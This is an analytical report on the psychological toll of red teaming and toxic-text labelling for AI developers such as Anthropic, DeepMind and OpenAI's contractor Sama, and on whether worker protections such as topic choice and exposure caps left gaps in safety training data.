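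Workers in the wider group of content workers reported other effects. One could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts about crimes against children or severe violence. Another felt less empathy. Two often went over past decisions outside working hours and felt guilty about them. A worker also warned that becoming hardened to harmful material could cloud a person's judgement. This would affect the data too, because a red teamer who no longer notices mild cruelty will stop marking it as harmful.

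The survey averages were less alarming than the interviews. Participants rated their sleep 3.46 out of 5, between "fair" and "good", and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare on average, at 2.56 on a seven-point scale. People who spent more hours a week with the content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36, or about 13% of the variation in sleep), as did those who worked longer without a break from it (0.43, or about 18%). These correlations cannot show that the content caused the bad sleep, and because only nine red teamers took the survey, they mostly reflect moderators and labellers.

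How well these results apply to the early crowdworkers depends partly on how many hours they worked. The red teamers in the *AURA* survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on content. Anthropic's 50 most prolific attackers averaged at most about 62 hours in eight months, roughly a month's work at the *AURA* median, and the other 274 averaged less than three hours over the same period. One interviewee who red teamed only occasionally was satisfied with a walk or a game of Tetris after seeing a disturbing image. That person is probably a better comparison for most of Anthropic's workers than the one who studied extremist blogs.

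The study also supports the concern that recruiting people from groups that chatbots insult puts more of the strain on those recruits. One interviewee wanted diverse teams but warned that people who repeatedly see offensive material about their own group can suffer long-term effects.

Low use of counselling is not good evidence that people are well. All 67 survey participants had access to professional support and 72% used it, but only five of the nine red teamers did. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who treated a public red-teaming event as safe because nobody visited the therapists on call. People may stay away because of stigma, lack of time or fear for their jobs. A quiet Slack channel or an optional survey that workers ignore is not good evidence of wellbeing either.

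Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on *AURA* and sometimes claim more than its evidence supports. They say red teamers report nightmares and symptoms of PTSD, but nightmares were rare on average in the survey, which did not diagnose anyone. They also quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024 that red teaming had taken "a deep emotional toll" on them. These accounts are good evidence that the work can hurt people, but they don't show how often it does, and neither do the developers' surveys.

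### What studies of content moderators add

Content moderation has been studied more than red teaming, and the research includes diagnoses by trained interviewers, which the red-teaming studies lack. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied two groups of moderators. In the first, 166 people in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines completed questionnaires. About 26% scored above the usual cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the cut-off for depression.

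The second group, in the Seattle area, was much smaller but allowed a better test. It included 19 moderators and, for comparison, 26 people who labelled ordinary data or provided technical support. All of them filled in questionnaires and then spoke to interviewers with clinical training.

| Measure | Moderators (19) | Comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
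| Current PTSD, interview | 5% (one person) | 0% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | 16% (three people) | 0% |
| Major depression at some point in life, interview | 58% | 27% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

The questionnaires suggested five cases of PTSD among the moderators, while the interviewers diagnosed one. A questionnaire can identify people who may need help, but a score above its cut-off is not a diagnosis, so readers should be careful with the high percentages from the international group. On the questionnaires, the moderators and comparison workers did not differ significantly in PTSD or depression.

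The interviews did find more severe PTSD symptoms among moderators than among comparison workers, although the moderators' average was still low. Part of that difference is probably because interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had, but only one of the comparison workers had. Psychiatrists' diagnostic manual counts repeated exposure to traumatic material at work as a qualifying trauma.

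Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that ratio is based on three people, all of them moderators. If three cases had fallen at random among the 45 participants, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time. The difference in lifetime depression is based on more cases, but the researchers did not test anyone before they took the job, so some of those people may already have been depressed. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed significantly in depression.

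How many hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not predict their symptoms. Negative thoughts about themselves, general stress and a habit of avoiding problems were better predictors, and moderators who thought poorly of their workplace's culture were more depressed. The study may have missed a harmful effect of exposure, because most moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material and so their exposure varied little.

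These findings apply only in part to the early red teamers. The moderators handled images and videos of real abuse, terrorism and pornography, while the crowdworkers mostly dealt with text that they knew a machine had written. The international group spent an average of three hours a day on upsetting content, so its members would match the 62 hours of Anthropic's most prolific attackers in about 21 working days. But moderators do not have to invent the abuse, so the study does not measure guilt over having written it. The importance of workplace culture may be the most useful lesson for a developer, because many crowdworkers had no workplace and few colleagues to talk to.

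### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

The best-known account of psychological harm from this period concerns data labeling rather than red teaming. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya label passages of toxic text. The work began in November 2021, the same month Anthropic started collecting its red team attacks. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a toxic-text filter, which it later used in ChatGPT.

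The Kenyan workers read passages and sorted them by type of harm, which was not red teaming because they did not attack a chatbot. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. One worker told *TIME* he had suffered recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. They said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, although Sama put the number at 70. Sama ended the work in February 2022, months ahead of schedule.

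Four interviews are too few to establish how many of the few dozen workers suffered, but the accounts are specific and serious. They fit the pattern in the DeepMind studies, in which people who read toxic text for hours reported worse effects than people who tried to provoke it and often failed. The Kenyan workers had a heavier load than either group and much less choice over what they read. Their experience is therefore not evidence of what happened to Anthropic's or DeepMind's red teamers, whose mild survey results don't show that preparing safety data was harmless.

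### Lawsuits over psychological injury

Content moderators were the first to take such complaints to court on a large scale. In September 2018 a former moderator sued Facebook in California, alleging that constant exposure to violent images had given her PTSD. Others joined the case, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators without admitting wrongdoing. Gillespie and colleagues note that moderators have supported such claims by pointing out that the diagnostic manual recognizes work-related exposure.

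A suit filed in California in January 2025 concerns work closer to red teaming. Contractors for Scale AI alleged that they had to write and assess disturbing prompts on subjects such as violence and child abuse without adequate psychological support. They claimed that the company had misled them about what the job involved, that some of them had developed PTSD and other conditions, and that people who sought help faced retaliation. Scale AI said that it warned contractors about sensitive material, let them opt out and offered wellness programmes. Neither side's account is a court finding.

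Neither case concerns the red teams of 2021 and 2022. No lawsuit from those workers is known, but that is only weak evidence that they were unharmed. Most of Anthropic's red teamers earned about $50 or less from the project, and someone who felt shaken after an afternoon of the work could have switched to a different task much more easily than hired a lawyer.

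## How were the workers protected, and did protection leave gaps in the data?

Anthropic and DeepMind protected workers mainly by helping them avoid material that upset them. This probably left the data with fewer examples of some of the worst harms. DeepMind's researchers say this is partly why Sparrow did not improve on five rules, but their figures fit that explanation for at most three of them. Anthropic's data don't show whether protection left gaps, because the company published no record of the subjects workers avoided.

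### What Anthropic offered, and to whom

Before collecting attacks, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic read studies of content moderation and used their professional contacts to find and interview people who had dealt with similar risks at large technology companies. They built much of the interviewees' advice into the task.

Attackers saw a warning that described the kinds of content they might encounter and explained why Anthropic wanted it. The company did not require them to cover any particular subject and encouraged them to stay within their own "risk tolerance". It also suggested taking breaks, going for a walk, having tea with a friend, practising mindfulness, limiting their time on the work and switching to milder tasks. But MTurk workers earned nothing during breaks, so someone making $15 an hour would lose $2.50 by taking a ten-minute walk.

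Warnings probably do little to make upsetting material easier to bear. According to *The use of trigger warnings on social media*, six experiments with college students found that such warnings neither meaningfully helped nor harmed them. A warning can still be useful if it leads someone to turn down the task.

Reviewers read conversations that other people had written, so they could not choose the topics. Anthropic showed them a preview of each conversation and let them skip it. It assigned reviews only to Upwork freelancers, whom it paid by the hour and knew better than its other workers. The freelancers shared a Slack channel where they could discuss the work, or anything else, with each other and the researchers.

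| Protection | Anthropic's MTurk attackers | Anthropic's Upwork reviewers | DeepMind's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information beforehand | Specific warning | Specific warning | Informed consent |
| Control over material | Free choice of topic | Preview, then skip | Skip any task or rule |
| Limit on exposure | Advice only | Advice only | Caps on sensitive material |
| Hourly pay | No | Yes | Unreported |
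| Shared Slack channel for support | No | Yes | Unreported |
| Published wellbeing survey | No | Yes | Yes |

MTurk attackers wrote most of the data but had fewer protections than the reviewers. Anthropic considered reviewing riskier than attacking, which was reasonable given what moderators had reported about reading other people's abuse. That risk justified giving reviewers previews, but it didn't justify leaving most attackers without a support channel or a published survey.

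Some evidence supports giving people control over what they see. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which moderators felt less distress when software blurred content and let them reveal only what they needed. In another study, pleasant images during breaks did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text. Anthropic's preview resembles the blurring, but the company did not compare reviewers who had it with reviewers who did not.

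### DeepMind's limits on exposure

At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues assigned each attacker a rule, so they could not rely on free choice of topic to protect participants. They let participants skip any task or rule without penalty, and limited how many examples they collected for each sensitive rule and how often one person could see certain harms. They raised these limits only if participants did not report an effect on their wellbeing. They had run two pilots first, but few participants in them reported any harmful language.

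The option to skip protects only workers who use it, and someone who needs the money or wants to please the client may carry on. A limit applies whether or not the worker asks for it. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about warnings: social media users choose to look at content, whereas crowdworkers see it as part of a paid job, which changes what their consent means.

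A limit per person need not reduce the total amount of data, because the developer can recruit more people. If each person may rate at most five conversations about sexual aggression, 200 people can still supply 1,000 ratings. A limit per rule, however, caps the total no matter how many people take part. DeepMind used both kinds of limit but did not publish the numbers, so it is unclear which one restricted how much data it collected.

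### Who checked the plans?

Anthropic's ethical review was informal and internal. Its researchers read the relevant literature, consulted experts, tried the tasks in-house and kept changing the interface. One of the project's two leaders also did the interviews, literature review and surveys meant to protect workers. This put someone with authority in charge of their welfare, but nobody outside the project had to approve the plan. American rules on research with human subjects mostly apply to federally funded work, so a private company can usually do without a formal review board.

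An ethics committee reviewed the design and pay of DeepMind's study and approved the process for labelling harm. Glaese and colleagues call the committee "independent" in the main text and "internal" in an appendix, so it probably belonged to DeepMind but was separate from the research team.

A committee can refuse permission or demand changes, which is an advantage over researchers checking their own work. But DeepMind did not report what its committee asked for, and approval of a plan is not evidence that the protections worked. Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully. Ganguli and colleagues list how to protect red teamers among the questions they wished the field had already answered.

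### Did DeepMind's limits weaken Sparrow?

DeepMind collected 15 times as many ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions as for the rule against sexual aggression. This was partly to protect the workers and partly because the team started on the more harmful rules later.

After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in only 8% of adversarial conversations. But the training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was partly because they collected less data on some rules, including these five, out of concern for raters.

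The table compares these five rules with six others. The number of violations is estimated from the number of ratings and the published violation rate.

| Rule | Ratings | Violations (approximate) | Among the five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,168 | 222 | Yes |
| Legal advice | 1,022 | 82 | Yes |
| Insults | 562 | 79 | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 546 | 76 | Yes |
| Microaggressions | 515 | 52 | Yes |
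| Feelings or opinions | 4,302 | 1,764 | No |
| Financial advice | 1,013 | 162 | No |
| Attacks on identity | 547 | 82 | No |
| Hate or harassment | 539 | 75 | No |
| Threats | 517 | 47 | No |
| Sexual aggression | 284 | 37 | No |

The explanation is plausible for insults, stereotypes and microaggressions, which had between 515 and 562 ratings each. It fits medical and legal advice poorly, because these had more ratings than the median for all rules (932), and some of this advice, such as advice about a tenancy agreement, is unlikely to distress anyone.

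Only 8% of the ratings for legal advice recorded a violation, which gave the model about as many bad examples as it had for insults. A shortage of data may have contributed there too, but it arose because attacks seldom succeeded, not because DeepMind was protecting its raters. Medical advice had plenty of both ratings and violations.

DeepMind tested 18 rules, and seven of them had fewer than 600 ratings. Three of those seven failed to improve, compared with two of the other 11. The other four of the seven improved with as little data as those three, or less. If the five failures had occurred at random, three or more would have been among the seven about 27% of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence that a shortage of ratings caused the failures.

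Glaese and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that Sparrow could search the web and often found convincing pages that supported medical or financial answers, or even stereotypes. This explanation fits medical advice well and could easily extend to legal advice. But by the same reasoning we would expect trouble with financial advice, which is not among the five, and the explanation explains little about insults.

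They also point out that many of the people who chose Sparrow's best replies had never worked on the rules. Someone who asks about a rash may well prefer a confident diagnosis to a suggestion to see a doctor, without knowing that the diagnosis breaks a rule. DeepMind rewarded Sparrow both for replies people preferred and for following the rules, so the two rewards would then have conflicted. This is probably the best explanation for medical and legal advice. It explains insults less well, since few people prefer a reply that insults them.

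The quality of the microaggression ratings may have mattered as much as their number. Raters often disagreed about what counted as a microaggression, so another 500 uncertain ratings might have helped only a little.

DeepMind did not test any of these explanations, but it could have tested the effect of scarce data without exposing anyone to more abuse. It had thousands of ratings for rules that were harmless to test, such as the one against claiming to have a body. The researchers could have cut those ratings to about 500 per rule, retrained Sparrow and checked whether it broke those rules more often.

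### What free choice may have left out

Anthropic's protections could have similarly left gaps in its data. Child abuse, self-harm and trafficking were among the less common subjects in its sample, and many people would refuse to write about them. Workers who felt that way would have avoided these subjects if they followed the advice on risk tolerance.

The data contain only the attacks that people made, so the total number of attacks on a subject can't show whether some workers avoided it. Anthropic's 50 most prolific workers wrote about 31,000 attacks. Suppose each would have devoted 1% of their attacks to self-harm if the subject had not upset them, for a total of about 310. If half of these workers avoided the subject, about 155 would remain. The total would be the same if nobody avoided it but everyone thought of it half as often.

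Workers had other reasons to avoid such subjects. The instructions emphasised offensive language, and some people may have worried about typing requests about child abuse into a company's software. The released data identifies each worker by number, so researchers can check whether a few people wrote most of the attacks on a subject, but they cannot tell why the others avoided it.

Reviewing may also have hidden some of these attacks. Anthropic's topic counts come from the reviewers, who could skip a conversation after seeing the preview. Ganguli and colleagues do not report how often reviewers skipped conversations or how Anthropic replaced them. If reviewers skipped the most disturbing conversations and nobody else read them, the counts understate the worst subjects.

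Developers can remedy this by recording which subjects workers avoid. Before starting, workers could privately tick the subjects they did not want to see, so the developer would know where it needed other volunteers. DeepMind could have learned much the same from its skip button, but Glaese and colleagues do not report how often participants skipped each rule.

Workers might welcome this kind of choice. Qian and colleagues held design sessions with 15 people who create crowdwork tasks, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives. Workers valued clear, specific warnings and the chance to make an informed decision, while some task designers feared that too much detail would put people off. Warnings are often meant to let workers turn down a task, but this leaves the developer with a smaller and less varied group, and the people who leave may be those who know most about the harm.

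Kim and colleagues faced this problem in their study of prejudice against graduates of regional Korean universities. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, they turned away seven whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested symptoms such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling. This was a sensible precaution in a study that asked people to relive discrimination, but it may have excluded some of the people the prejudice had hurt most, whose experience the researchers wanted to use.

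### Learning more from fewer examples

One way to reduce workers' exposure to harmful content without weakening the chatbot is to use classifiers that need fewer training conversations. DeepMind's rule-by-rule classifier, trained on about 190 conversations, beat a general safety classifier trained on twice as many.

Human exposure fell by less than this suggests. Each rule needed two ratings and each rater judged at most five rules, so each conversation needed at least five readers if DeepMind used only its 12 harm rules, and at least ten if it used all 23. The published scores also combine all the rules, so they do not show how well the method works for a rare and upsetting harm such as sexual aggression.

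The experiment tested only the classifier, so any benefit to the raters' wellbeing is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Attacks written by models

Another option is to have one language model write attacks on another, a method that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the method found groups of people whom a chatbot discussed offensively, and leaks of personal information and training data.

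DeepMind used a simple version of automated red teaming to train Sparrow. The researchers asked a language model to list questions of a given kind, such as "medical", "legal" or "sexual". Sparrow answered them and the rule classifier scored the answers, so nobody had to write the questions or read the replies.

But the classifier had learned from people's ratings. If those ratings included only about 37 examples of sexual aggression, a thousand new sexual questions would not teach it to recognise other kinds. The results for medical and legal advice are consistent with this, since DeepMind generated questions on both and Sparrow still did not improve. Adding attacks to the training reduced violations overall, but that comparison combined human and machine-written attacks, so how much the machine-written ones contributed is unknown.

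Automated attacks have since become much more common. Feffer, Qian and colleagues, for example, used only automated attacks in their 2026 experiment. Developers still use people, including in-house teams, outside experts and members of the public who report faults for a reward. Kim and colleagues cite research in which human red teams were better at finding stereotypes that depend on context or culture.

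Automation may also make the remaining human work harder, even if it could reduce the total amount. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes how crowdworkers in general get more of the sensitive tasks, including simulating harmful behaviour to test AI systems, as software takes over routine labelling. Pendse and colleagues expect something similar in red teaming, where people may have to produce the extreme material that automated attackers handle badly.

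Researchers have tested automated attacks on chatbots, but the studies described here did not test whether automating attacks improves red teamers' wellbeing. The closest evidence comes from one interviewee, who was relieved to work from a prepared list of prompts.

### Fewer specialists or more volunteers?

Trained specialists could take over the most upsetting subjects. They would know what they had agreed to, and a company could offer them regular support. They might also judge some answers better, particularly those about weapons or medicine. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI's account of its work with outside red teamers acknowledges the risk of psychological harm and recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

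The drawback is that each specialist would see much more harmful content. If ten people had produced all of Anthropic's attacks at two sets an hour, each would have spent about 390 hours on them, compared with at most about 62 hours for the company's most prolific workers. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who spent more hours a week with harmful content tended to sleep worse.

Spreading the work among many volunteers reduces each person's exposure to harmful material but exposes more people to it. Newcomers also have less practice at attacking the model and coping with what they see. The better choice depends on whether harm builds up gradually or can come from a single bad conversation, and research on red teamers does not yet show which. For now, it seems sensible to use specialists where judging an answer takes expertise, and to share the rest among people who have agreed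 to work on the subject involved.

### Workplace measures proposed since

Pendse and colleagues (2025) look for ideas in other jobs that involve playing a role or dealing with distressing material. Actors use "de-roling" routines to separate themselves from a character after a performance. A red teamer could similarly use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it afterwards. They borrow from therapists the idea of varying people's assignments, and from newsrooms the idea of having a staff member watch for signs of distress. They also propose paid peer supporters, counselling that is clearly independent of the employer, and a professional body that could bargain for time to recover.

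Pendse and colleagues did not test these measures on red teamers, and the evidence they cite from other occupations is mixed. In one study, content moderators who talked to colleagues tended to be less distressed, as did those who had mental health services available, but using the services made no significant difference. People may seek counselling because they already feel worse, which could hide a benefit.

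Zhang and colleagues had earlier made eight recommendations, including ongoing training, adjustable tools, flexible support and clearer career paths. They discussed these in workshops with 14 people, only one of whom identified as an AI tester, in a volunteer role. The participants broadly supported the ideas but raised practical objections. One said they would be less likely to attend a career event during hours that counted towards a production target. The researchers asked whether the recommendations sounded useful but did not test whether they reduced distress.

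Some protective tools could also interfere with the work. One person in the earlier interviews needed a black-and-white filter to look at images, while another wanted them unfiltered to understand the context. Software that softened a chatbot's insults before a red teamer saw them could hide the detail that made one reply worse than another. Letting people reveal the original when they need it would reduce this problem.

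Many of these proposals assume that red teamers have an employer, regular colleagues and some job security. Even people who work for a technology company through a supplier may not get the same support. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors". Someone who takes a single task on MTurk is even less likely to benefit from a peer supporter or a career path. For that person, protection has to be part of the task: a specific warning, paid breaks, a limit on upsetting material and a way to skip it without losing money.
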